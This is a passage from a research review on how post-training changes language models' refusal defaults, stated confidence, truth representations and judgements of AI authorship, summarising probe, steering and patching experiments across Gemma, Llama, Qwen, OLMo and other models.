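Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that post-training also adds features. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, an SAE with one dictionary shared by two models. Each feature has a direction in each model, and a feature whose base-model direction has zero length appears to be chat-only. They showed that standard crosscoder training makes many features look chat-only when the base model also has them. After they changed the training method, some chat-only features remained, including one for false information and several for different kinds of refusal. Some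 of the mechanism between recognizing a name and declining to answer may therefore be new.

### Declining as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku by working out which features activate or suppress others on individual prompts. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model tends to decline by default. A name activates "unknown name" features, which add to this tendency. If the model recognizes the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups, and the model answers.

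The researchers tested this circuit with two prompts asking which sport a person plays. The model declined to answer about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, but named a seemingly random sport when they boosted the known-answer features. When they suppressed those features for Michael Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word that suggested uncertainty. But boosting the unknown-name features was not enough to make it decline to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

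Without the chat format, the same model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". This ties the default of declining to answer to the assistant's role, which the model learns mainly in post-training. However, the model had already been post-trained, so this is not a comparison with a base model.

### Different defaults in small models

If post-training sets the default, models with different post-training could have different defaults. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared three tuned models on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 488 were about events after the models' training data ended, and the rest were about earlier facts, both famous and obscure.

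The models had almost the same overall accuracy, 30% to 32%, but very different refusal rates. Llama 3.2 3B declined 475 of the 487 post-cutoff questions it didn't answer correctly (97.5%). The rate was 37% for Qwen3-1.7B and in between for Gemma 2 2B. Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default, while Llama declines by default, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The conclusion about Llama rests on its refusal rate, but a model that answers by default and is very good at detecting unfamiliar questions could have the same rate.

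Nearly every post-cutoff question names a year, so a model could also score well by declining whenever it sees a recent date. Qwen seems to do something close to this, since it got 156 of the earlier questions wrong and declined none of them. Llama also declines for reasons other than dates. It declined 62.9% of the questions in PopQA, a general set of factual questions, while Qwen declined 1.7%.

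Kazei argues that the default "appears to be a post-training property" and points to a stage in Llama 3's post-training in which developers looked for questions the model answered confidently but wrongly, and generated refusals for it to learn from. Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. But Ferrando and colleagues note that Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training data that encourages refusals, which would fit Gemma's intermediate rate. The three models also differ in their pretraining, and Kazei didn't test their base versions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

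*Stick to What You Know* (2026) gives more direct evidence by varying the data for supervised fine-tuning. The model trained on one version declined many more unanswerable questions, across three kinds of question, than the models trained on the others. It also declined most often on a separate test of factual accuracy, so at least part of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to decline any question.

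Kazei's steering experiments also support the view that the default of refusing is separate from what the model knows. Steering Qwen away from refusing turned most of its refusals into wrong answers, while at least 93% of its correct answers stayed correct. Qwen had therefore refused few questions whose answers it knew. Steering it towards refusing made all its wrong answers open with words typical of a refusal, but only 30% became refusals. Just forcing it to open with those words had about the same effect.

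The refusal rate also depends on the strength of the steering. In Kazei's experiments on Gemma 2 2B, adding a very large steering vector turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals. Steering vectors shorter than the activation vector turned 30% to 40% into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Kazei used a different direction from Ferrando and colleagues, but the result suggests that their figure of almost 100% overstates the feature's effect at ordinary strengths.

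The elicitation hypothesis is therefore right about the signal for a known name, which the model has before post-training. Post-training sets whether the model answers or declines by default. It is unclear whether post-training also teaches the model to use the signal when deciding whether to answer, because these experiments do not show whether a base model, given a few examples of answering and declining, would decline for the names it does not know.

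### A familiar name is not a known answer

A model can recognize a name without knowing the fact someone asks for. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known one that he didn't write. Its known-entity features were weakly active, and when researchers suppressed them strongly, the model declined to answer.

Ferrando and colleagues couldn't test for this problem properly because they discarded the names that fell between known and unknown. There are many such names. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) reports that, in a similar dataset, Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one fact correctly and got at least one wrong for 1,865 of 3,669 entities.

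*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and knowledge separately in Bielik, a family of tuned Polish models. The names included those of 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. A probe read the model's activations at the end of a question asking who the person was. The model then answered five times, and another language model judged whether all five answers were correct, by a strict standard and by a more lenient one.

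| Bielik model | Probe AUROC, famous against invented | Famous athletes all correct, strict | Famous athletes all correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Even in the smallest model, a probe could separate famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but the model could rarely describe the famous athletes without making something up. The probe also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, so it wasn't just detecting odd spellings. Probes trained to predict whether the model would describe a famous athlete correctly gave inconsistent results. One reached 0.93, but several did no better than a probe trained on shuffled labels.

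The objection is therefore correct about what these features detect. A model that relies on familiarity will decline to answer about unfamiliar names and invent details about familiar ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that the gap between knowing an entity's name and knowing when it was founded widens as the entity becomes more prominent. Models answered 37% to 47% of founding-year questions incorrectly, compared with under 1% of questions about capital cities.

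Post-training doesn't automatically connect even the familiarity signal to declining. The Bielik models declined twice in 2,520 answers about athletes. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma 4 12B often declined under the same instructions. It declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 7 of the 42 famous ones, which gives a d' of about 1.1. Brzezinka attributes the difference between the models to tuning, though their pretraining also differed.

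Newer models can fail at recognition itself. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognized nearly all the public figures tested but also claimed to know 14% to 20% of the invented names.

Base models may also have a more specific signal of whether they can recall a particular fact. Tamoyan and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 and Pythia base models just before each model gave an answer, such as a film's director. The probes reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on both sizes of Gemma 2. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the signal was absent before training and appeared early in pretraining.

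But under their labels, a fact counted as known if more of the answer's tokens were among the model's top 500 predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. A fact could therefore count as known even if the right answer ranked 400th. The probes may be separating facts the model rates as plausible from facts it rates as very unlikely, which is easier than predicting whether its answer will be right. For the Pythia model, the probe was also only 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the baseline.

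Ferrando and colleagues did compare right answers with wrong ones, leaving out refusals. Their best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.732, but they found it in a chat model from the earlier Gemma generation, so it may not predate post-training.

On PopQA, Kazei found that probes on the tuned Llama 3.2 3B predicted correct answers 24.9 percentage points better than the wording of the question did. The margin was 4.4 points for the tuned Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't explain the gap. Most of Llama's margin remained when Kazei left out its refusals. Llama's training to decline questions it would get wrong may have strengthened this signal, or the base model may already have had it. Running the same probes on the base version of Llama 3.2 3B would help distinguish these explanations.

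## Confidence stated in words, and models trained to state it

When a user asks a tuned model how sure it is, the model replies with a number or a phrase such as "fairly confident". This reply is generated text like any other, so it may reflect the model's chance of being right or be little more than a habitual phrase. A tuned model's activations often contain a better estimate of that chance than the one it states. Ordinary assistant training does little to bring the stated confidence in line with the internal estimate, but further training can do so.

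### Probes and stated scores

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, two tuned models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual tests, ten times per question, and gave a confidence from 1 to 100 with each answer. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the activations at the last position before the answer. It learned from the model's attempts at 10,000 other TriviaQA questions, which another language model had graded as right or wrong. The other three tests were therefore new to the probe. These are the results for Qwen:

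| Test | Accuracy | ECE of stated score | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The TriviaQA comparison favors the probe, because only the probe had learned from graded TriviaQA answers. Using graded answers to rescale the stated scores reduced their ECE on TriviaQA to 0.013, slightly better than the probe's, so most of that gap came from stated confidence that was too high by default. But the same rescaling left an average ECE of 0.274 on the other three tests, compared with about 0.056 for the probe. The probe was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.812 on EntityQuestions. The activations therefore contained information that the stated score lacked.

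Most of that information is about which questions the model can answer. When Qwen gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe hardly separated the right ones from the wrong ones (AUROC 0.650). It also missed consistent errors. Its average confidence was still 0.67 on multiple-choice questions where the model chose the same wrong answer however the options were ordered.

As with any probe, this doesn't show that the model uses the information. For example, in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong result in an early step of arithmetic problems. In all five model variants, a probe detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98, but the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong. The models' stated confidence took only two values, with about the same error rate at each. However,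 the researchers had trained the probe to find planted errors, so a probe trained to predict failures might have done better.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) changed activations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, to find out what a model's stated confidence depends on. They found a representation of confidence at the line break just after the answer, which the model later copies to the position where it gives its rating. When they replaced the activations at that line break with those from a low-confidence question, the model stated lower confidence, even though the text of the question and answer had not changed. Gemma's stated confidence therefore draws on an internal representation. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, so it was informative but far from perfect.

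### What ordinary assistant training changes

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with the probability a model gave to its chosen answer, using 30 base and tuned models and eight classification tasks. If assistant training builds the connection between the two, they should agree better in tuned models. The average correlation was 0.118 for base models and 0.172 for tuned ones, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence was higher in tuned models, at 0.287 compared with 0.191 in base models.

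The correlation may understate the effect of tuning, because tuned models often give their chosen answer a probability close to 1, which leaves little variation for the stated score to correlate with. On two sets of open questions, tuned models usually showed a stronger correlation than base models. The prompts also differed: base models got two worked examples, while tuned models got formatting instructions.

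Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found worse calibration in tuned models when they explicitly asked the models to state their confidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares matched pairs of base and tuned models and reports higher confidence after tuning, but no uniform change in calibration. Assistant training thus most consistently shifts the confidence that models state by default towards "very sure".

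Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that the model has an intact internal signal of its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, they found one direction in the model's activations that predicted how often it would answer a question correctly and another that predicted the confidence it would state. The two were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. This fits their view and also suggests that the base model lacks a good way to turn the signal into stated confidence.

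The researchers then steered tuned models with confidence directions from the corresponding base models. The average confidence of the tuned Qwen model fell from 88.4% to 38.6%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 87.8% to 11.4%. Base models therefore already have a way of expressing more or less confidence, and it survives assistant training. But the researchers had built these directions by prompting the model to state high or low confidence on the same question and comparing the two cases. These directions capture how confident the model sounds, so their transfer is not evidence that the correctness signal survived.

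Lowering a model's default stated confidence does not necessarily make that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) traced inflated confidence in two tuned 3-billion-parameter models to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Steering those components cut the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA from 0.570 to 0.020, with a Brier score of 0.161. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.160. Llama's low ECE could therefore come from giving almost every answer the same low confidence score.

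### Teaching a model to state the signal

Xi and colleagues then trained a model to state the confidence that the probe had measured. They took Qwen3-14B's own reasoning and answers to TriviaQA questions, replaced each confidence figure with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of these examples. The resulting model stated its confidence without the probe. Its ECE was 0.024 on TriviaQA and averaged 0.113 on the other three tests, where the original tuned model averaged 0.542. Training on examples that kept the original confidence figures made the base model overconfident, with an average ECE of 0.522 on those three tests.

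Xi and colleagues also ran this experiment starting from the tuned model instead of the base model, a rare comparison. For Qwen, ECE on the three tests was 0.135 from the tuned model and 0.113 from the base model. For Ministral, the figures were 0.142 and 0.140. Earlier assistant training gave the models no advantage in learning to state their confidence, which is hard to explain if that training had already built an important part of the ability.

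A comparison of training labels suggests that the training mostly taught the model to read a signal it already had. The researchers also tried labelling each example with the share of the model's attempts at that question that were correct. This share estimated the model's performance more accurately than the probe's score did, but the student trained on it was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.227 on the three tests. Their explanation is that the probe's scores reflect what the activations encode, so a student can learn to reproduce them on new questions, while the share of correct attempts also depends on things the activations don't encode, which the student can only memorize. This is plausible, but it assumes that the tuned model's activations, which the probe used, encode much the same information as those of the base model, from which the student started.

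Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to state confidence that is "faithful", meaning that it matches how consistently the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly, whether or not that answer is right. By this standard, a model that repeats the same error every time should state high confidence.

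Their models first learned the output format through supervised fine-tuning, then went through reinforcement learning on 2,000 PopQA questions. The model attached a confidence score to each sentence it wrote and earned reward mainly for faithful scores, with further terms for correct answers, ordinary calibration and format. The model also predicted what share of its own scores would be faithful. If it predicted P and the true share was G, the researchers computed

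Z = 1 − (P − G)².

The training method multiplied the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z for responses with above-average faithfulness. The model therefore learned most from faithful responses whose faithfulness it had predicted well.

Faithfulness scores ranged from 0 to 1 and were averaged over ten datasets. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.60 before training, 0.77 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.84 with the metacognitive feedback. For Qwen3-8B the scores were 0.54, 0.51 and 0.83. The improvement carried over from trivia to mathematics and other tasks, so the models had learned more than which PopQA questions were hard. But the models had already been through assistant training, so the results can't show whether a base model would have learned as easily.

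### ESMA and the fictional facts

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to answer a simpler question: do you know this? Their method, Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA), adds random noise to a model's weights to make many slightly different variants. Each variant answers a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, says whether it knows the answer. It then earns points as follows:

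| | Says "yes, I know" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

The weights then move towards the variants with the most points, and the process repeats. Right answers need to earn points because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by answering every question wrongly and claiming to know nothing.

ESMA raised d' in all five small tuned models, from between 0.04 and 0.64 to between 0.89 and 1.02. Without this training, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95. The improvement carried over to a format that ESMA had not used, in which the model could reply "I don't know" instead of answering. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered correctly, or declined when it didn't know, on 78.1% of questions, up from 59.9% before the training.

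A model could achieve much of this by learning which trivia questions sound hard. To test this, the researchers first taught the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 half of the question-and-answer pairs in FictionalQA, a dataset about invented events. Its accuracy on the dataset rose from 1.45% to 51.64%. Nothing in pretraining could reveal which of these invented facts the model had learned. They then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia. When they asked the model whether it knew the answers to the fictional questions, d' was 0.65, up from 0.20 before ESMA.

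However, the result is weaker than it looks, because the d' of 0.65 depends on only a few answers. The share of questions on which the model's "yes" or "no" matched its performance fell from 53.92% to 48.97%. Its accuracy was 51.09%, so always answering "no" would have matched on 48.91%. A model with a d' of 0.65 can score that close to 48.91% only if it says "yes" to about one question in a thousand.

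Familiarity could also explain the result. One would expect an accuracy of about 50% if the model had learned the half of the facts it was taught and little else. It could then tell known from unknown facts by recognizing questions it had seen, without checking whether it could recall the answers.

Park and colleagues also found that the largest 10% of the weight changes produced about three-quarters of the improvement in d' on trivia, and they say the model may have a specialized subnetwork for metacognition. But 10% of this model's weights is about 150 million, so the finding doesn't show that training only activated a small existing circuit.

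### What a model learns about its own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what models learn from this kind of training. They trained each of ten base and tuned models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics were not in the training data. The models gave their predictions through an added output, as in the P(IK) experiments, and training also adjusted a small set of added weights.

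Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (r = 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of this difference may come from measuring confidence with the added output instead of a stated number.

The researchers then compared the predictions with another quantity, output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

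consistency = 1 − H / log M.

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options, which measures how spread out they are. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

On medical topics outside the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it reliably chose the wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, its predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Across all the models, predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on more distant ones.

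The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this ability carried over to other datasets. They learned to track accuracy later, and that ability did not carry over. Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to a first-person view, because the model uses its own tendency to answer one way or another. They compare tracking accuracy to what an outside observer could learn from the model's record. When they moved the added output to the middle of the network, its predictions still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy.

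Learning to report consistency supports the hypothesis that post-training unlocks an existing ability, while learning to track accuracy on familiar topics supports the hypothesis that it creates a new one. Consistency is available on any question and is closely related to sampled agreement, which is already well calibrated in base models. Models that quickly learn to report it, and can do so on new subjects, are therefore probably using an existing signal. Tracking accuracy on familiar topics looks more like new knowledge about the model, gained from seeing which answers were right.

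### Training on another model's record

A model that learns to predict its own accuracy may only be learning which questions are hard for models in general. The best check is to train it in the same way on another model's results. Kim and Moon (2026) ran this check on models that answer questions about images, in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* Before any training, they asked 26 open models to predict how well they would do on tasks such as counting objects and reading text. The predictions identified the harder of two kinds of task in only 52% of cases, with more weight given to pairs that had a larger gap in accuracy. The average accuracy of the other models identified the harder task in 94%.

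They then fine-tuned three models on about 1,600 prompts that asked the model to predict its accuracy, with its actual accuracy as the answer. In the control condition, the answers were the accuracy figures of another model with similar overall accuracy but different strengths. The researchers tested all the models on kinds of task not used in training.

| Model | Training record | Predicted minus actual accuracy, points | Correct choice of the easier task |
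|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | +15.6 | 48% |
| | Its own | +2.3 | 53% |
| | Another model's | −7.5 | 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | None | +12.8 | 57% |
| | Its own | −0.9 | 48% |
| | Another model's | −9.1 | 63% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | None | +14.8 | 50% |
| | Its own | +0.2 | 68% |
| | Another model's | +7.6 | 52% |

Models trained on their own records learned their overall accuracy. Training a model on another model's record instead moved its predictions towards that model's accuracy, so the result did depend on whose record was used. But training on its own record didn't reliably help a model predict which tasks would be hard for it, and two of the three models chose better after training on another model's record.

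Results for GLM-4.6V-Flash show why the control is necessary: a gain that looks like self-knowledge can also come from training on another model's record. The researchers measured the correlation between GLM's predictions and its particular strengths and weaknesses, after removing the difficulty that all models share. The correlation rose from about 0 to 0.36 after training on GLM's own record, and to 0.40 after training on the record of a model that tended to be strong where GLM was weak.

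Kim and Moon used three models and trained on only 21 to 25 kinds of task in each run, so they could easily have missed a small benefit. Still, their result is a reason for caution about ESMA and other training that lacks this control. Kadavath and colleagues' earlier P(IK) experiment gave similar evidence, since two models were equally good at predicting one model's successes. The fictional-facts test avoids the problem in principle, because only the trained model had learned those facts, but it has the weaknesses already described.

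Kim and Moon found more information about a model's particular strengths and weaknesses once it started answering. They averaged the probability each model gave to its own replies on five questions of each kind, without grading the replies. This average had a correlation of 0.26 with those strengths and weaknesses, compared with 0.12 for predictions made in advance. Other models' probabilities on the same questions had almost no correlation with them (−0.01). The confidence a model stated right after answering had a correlation about as weak as that of the advance predictions (0.13).

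### How much a little training shows

The number of training examples is a poor guide to whether training uncovered an ability or built one. Kim and Moon's 1,600 prompts were enough to correct a model's overall level of confidence, which requires only a new default, but not to teach the model its weaknesses. A linear probe of the activations before the model started solving also found little information about those weaknesses, and training can't connect stated confidence to a signal the model doesn't have yet. With more data, a model might memorize how well it does on each kind of task, but that would be a new skill.

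The case for an existing signal is much stronger when the training generalises to unfamiliar questions, as it did for output consistency and for Xi and colleagues' probe scores. Even then, the training adds an ability to report the signal. Part of that ability exists before any assistant training, since Kadavath and colleagues could improve a base model's P(True) with 20 examples in the prompt. But nobody has shown that a prompt alone can make a base model state its confidence as well as Xi and colleagues' fine-tuned version does. Until someone does, the evidence favours the view that the signal comes from pretraining and that ordinary assistant training leaves the ability to report it weak. Targeted training can strengthen that ability in both base models and assistants.

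## Truth and authorship: what the model represents and what it answers

Some of the most detailed comparisons of base and tuned models test simple judgements, such as whether a statement is true or whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Most of these judgements are not about the model itself, but each has a known right answer, so researchers can check separately whether the model represents the relevant information and whether its answer uses it. Post-training mostly leaves that information intact and changes how the model's answers use it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

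### Four comparisons inside Llama and Mistral

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with versions after SFT and with the finished Instruct models. To find where the models store facts, they first took pairs of statements that differ only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the true statement and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the false statement with the saved activations swapped in at one position and one layer, and measured how far the model's preference moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

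Repeating this for every position and layer gives a map of where the fact matters. The maps for base and tuned models correlated above 0.96 in 27 of 28 comparisons, and the exception came from a tuned Mistral model that did very badly on the task. The maps are coarse, because the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, but they show no sign that post-training moves facts to different positions or layers.

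The researchers also copied activations between the base and tuned models. Base-model activations almost always worked in the tuned model, while tuned-model activations often failed in the base model. The tuned models can therefore still use the old representations, but they have also developed new ones.

A model's truth direction here is its average activations on true statements minus its average on false ones. The directions were very similar in base and tuned models. When tested on a tuned model across six sets of statements, a probe built from the base model's direction scored between 2.3 points lower and 4.7 points higher in accuracy than the tuned model's own probe. Steering with the base model's direction also flipped the tuned models' answers about as well as steering with their own. This direction comes from pretraining. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes had an AUROC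 of 1.0 on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights.

The truth direction may not cover negated statements, though. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements at every layer of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The probes in layers 4 to 10 misclassified almost all negated statements, and only those from the middle layers on classified both kinds well. Du and colleagues took Llama's direction from layer 12, which Poulis and colleagues describe as transitional, and used six test sets, none of which consisted of negated statements.

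Refusal directions transferred less well from base to tuned models. Du and colleagues computed them from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. Gemma 2 9B gave a similar result. In the much smaller Qwen 1.5, removing the base model's direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% from removing its own. The method may explain part of the mismatch in Llama, because the base and tuned directions came from different positions in differently formatted prompts.

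The signal that a request is harmful seems to survive post-training better. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to the instruction-tuned versions. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 34 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on the main test set changed by at most 0.027. Tsatsos did not measure refusals, but the two studies together suggest that post-training changes how the model responds to a harmful request more than whether it detects one.

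To find out why tuned models differ in confidence from base models, Du and colleagues also examined entropy neurons, units in the last layer that sharpen or flatten the model's probabilities without changing their order, much as a temperature setting does. Of the ten they identified in each model, base and tuned versions shared eight to ten, with nearly the same weights, so changes to these neurons don't explain the change in confidence. But the researchers didn't compare how active the neurons were, and that could differ after post-training.

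### Judging who wrote a German text

Laubrock tested how well a model's answers use the signals it has. He had six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their tuned versions, classify German texts as written by a person or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study, so no model could have seen them in training.

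Base and tuned models received the same plain prompt, and Laubrock compared the probabilities they gave to the answers "human" and "AI". Here d' comes from how the model ranks the texts:

d' = √2 · z(AUROC).

This works even when a model almost always gives the same answer, as it did for more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions.

Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d' of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did as well or better, so the signal is largely ordinary vocabulary and style. The models' own answers separated the texts far less well. The table gives d' before and after post-training.

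| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

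Post-training lowered d' by 0.34 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The drop was 0.29 when averaged over three wordings of the prompt. But only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type got worse under all three wordings, so the average is a poor guide to any one model.

Many of Laubrock's values are negative, meaning the models leaned more towards "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. A default answer alone can't explain this reversed ranking. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe a problem that a default answer does cause. They asked the tuned Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and it always said yes, although half of the conclusions didn't follow. Its preference for "yes" was still usually stronger for valid conclusions (AUROC 0.89). Raising the threshold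 for "yes" increased its accuracy from 50% to 81%, and four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect, which makes this a clear case of elicitation.

This is probably because the models apply a rule that doesn't fit these texts. On the chats, most tuned models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, but the students had used more long words and adjectives than the AI. Probes trained on the newspaper segments also ranked the chats backwards in Gemma and Qwen, with a d' of about −0.5. A model can therefore have a negative d' without having a general authorship signal that it uses in reverse.

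Labelled examples in the prompt helped correct the rule. With 16 examples, sensitivity (d') rose reliably in 12 of 17 conditions. But the tuned model was still less sensitive than its base model in all five pairs that Laubrock compared this way, so the examples did not undo the loss from post-training.

Post-training also made the default answer more sensitive to the proportion of AI-written texts stated in the prompt. Raising that proportion from 20% to 80% would increase an ideal observer's log-odds for "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models' log-odds rose by 0.18 to 1.40, while those of five of the six tuned models rose by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of the difference is due to tuned models giving more extreme log-odds in general.

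### Locating the change

OLMo 2 and Apertus have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, SFT lowered d' from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 and from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus, and the later stages barely changed it. Most of the other comparisons followed the same pattern.

To find which layers caused the drop, Laubrock used model stitching, which works here because both checkpoints come from the same pretrained weights. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, d' was 0.59, at least as good as the base model's. When the two sources were swapped, d' was −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to cause the whole drop. SFT therefore changed more than how the last few layers choose words.

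A weakness of stitching is that a hybrid can be much worse than either of the models it came from, as the −0.50 result shows. The method can identify which weights are sufficient for the change, but not where the model computes it. On the chats, early base-model layers removed the effect of SFT in both models, but the first 8 SFT layers did not produce it.

Activation patching between the two checkpoints shows which parts of the prompt matter. These are the values of d' for Apertus on the textbook summaries, with patching after layer 16:

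| Positions patched | SFT model with base activations | Base model with SFT activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0.43 |
| The text | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| The question and answer cue after it | 0.41 | −0.42 |

In both Apertus and OLMo 2, swapping the activations on the text itself made almost no difference, while swapping those on the question and answer cue reversed the result. Below layer 14, however, the text's activations accounted for part of the change in Apertus but not in OLMo 2.

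The probe results are consistent with this. When a probe trained on one checkpoint was applied to the other, it lost little performance at the positions of the text but much more at the last position, where the answer forms. In four of the six families, for at least one type of text, even a probe trained on the tuned model itself did worse at the last position than one trained on the base model. In those cases, post-training seems to have weakened the signal at that position.

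*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) found something similar for behaviours trained into three models. Swapping the stored activations of the context between the original and fine-tuned models could transfer a behaviour or remove it, and a few positions accounted for most of the effect.

### Negated statements

Laubrock could not share the German texts because of confidentiality, copyright and consent, so other researchers can't repeat that experiment exactly. A second experiment used public data, and a published script reruns its main analyses. The models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes on all six base models reached the maximum d' of 4.54, but the models' answers varied widely.

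| Model | d' of answers, base | d' of answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Here, post-training fixed the answers of four models. The evidence is weaker for the two Gemma models, because their base versions gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False". In Apertus and OLMo 2, the fix appeared during supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

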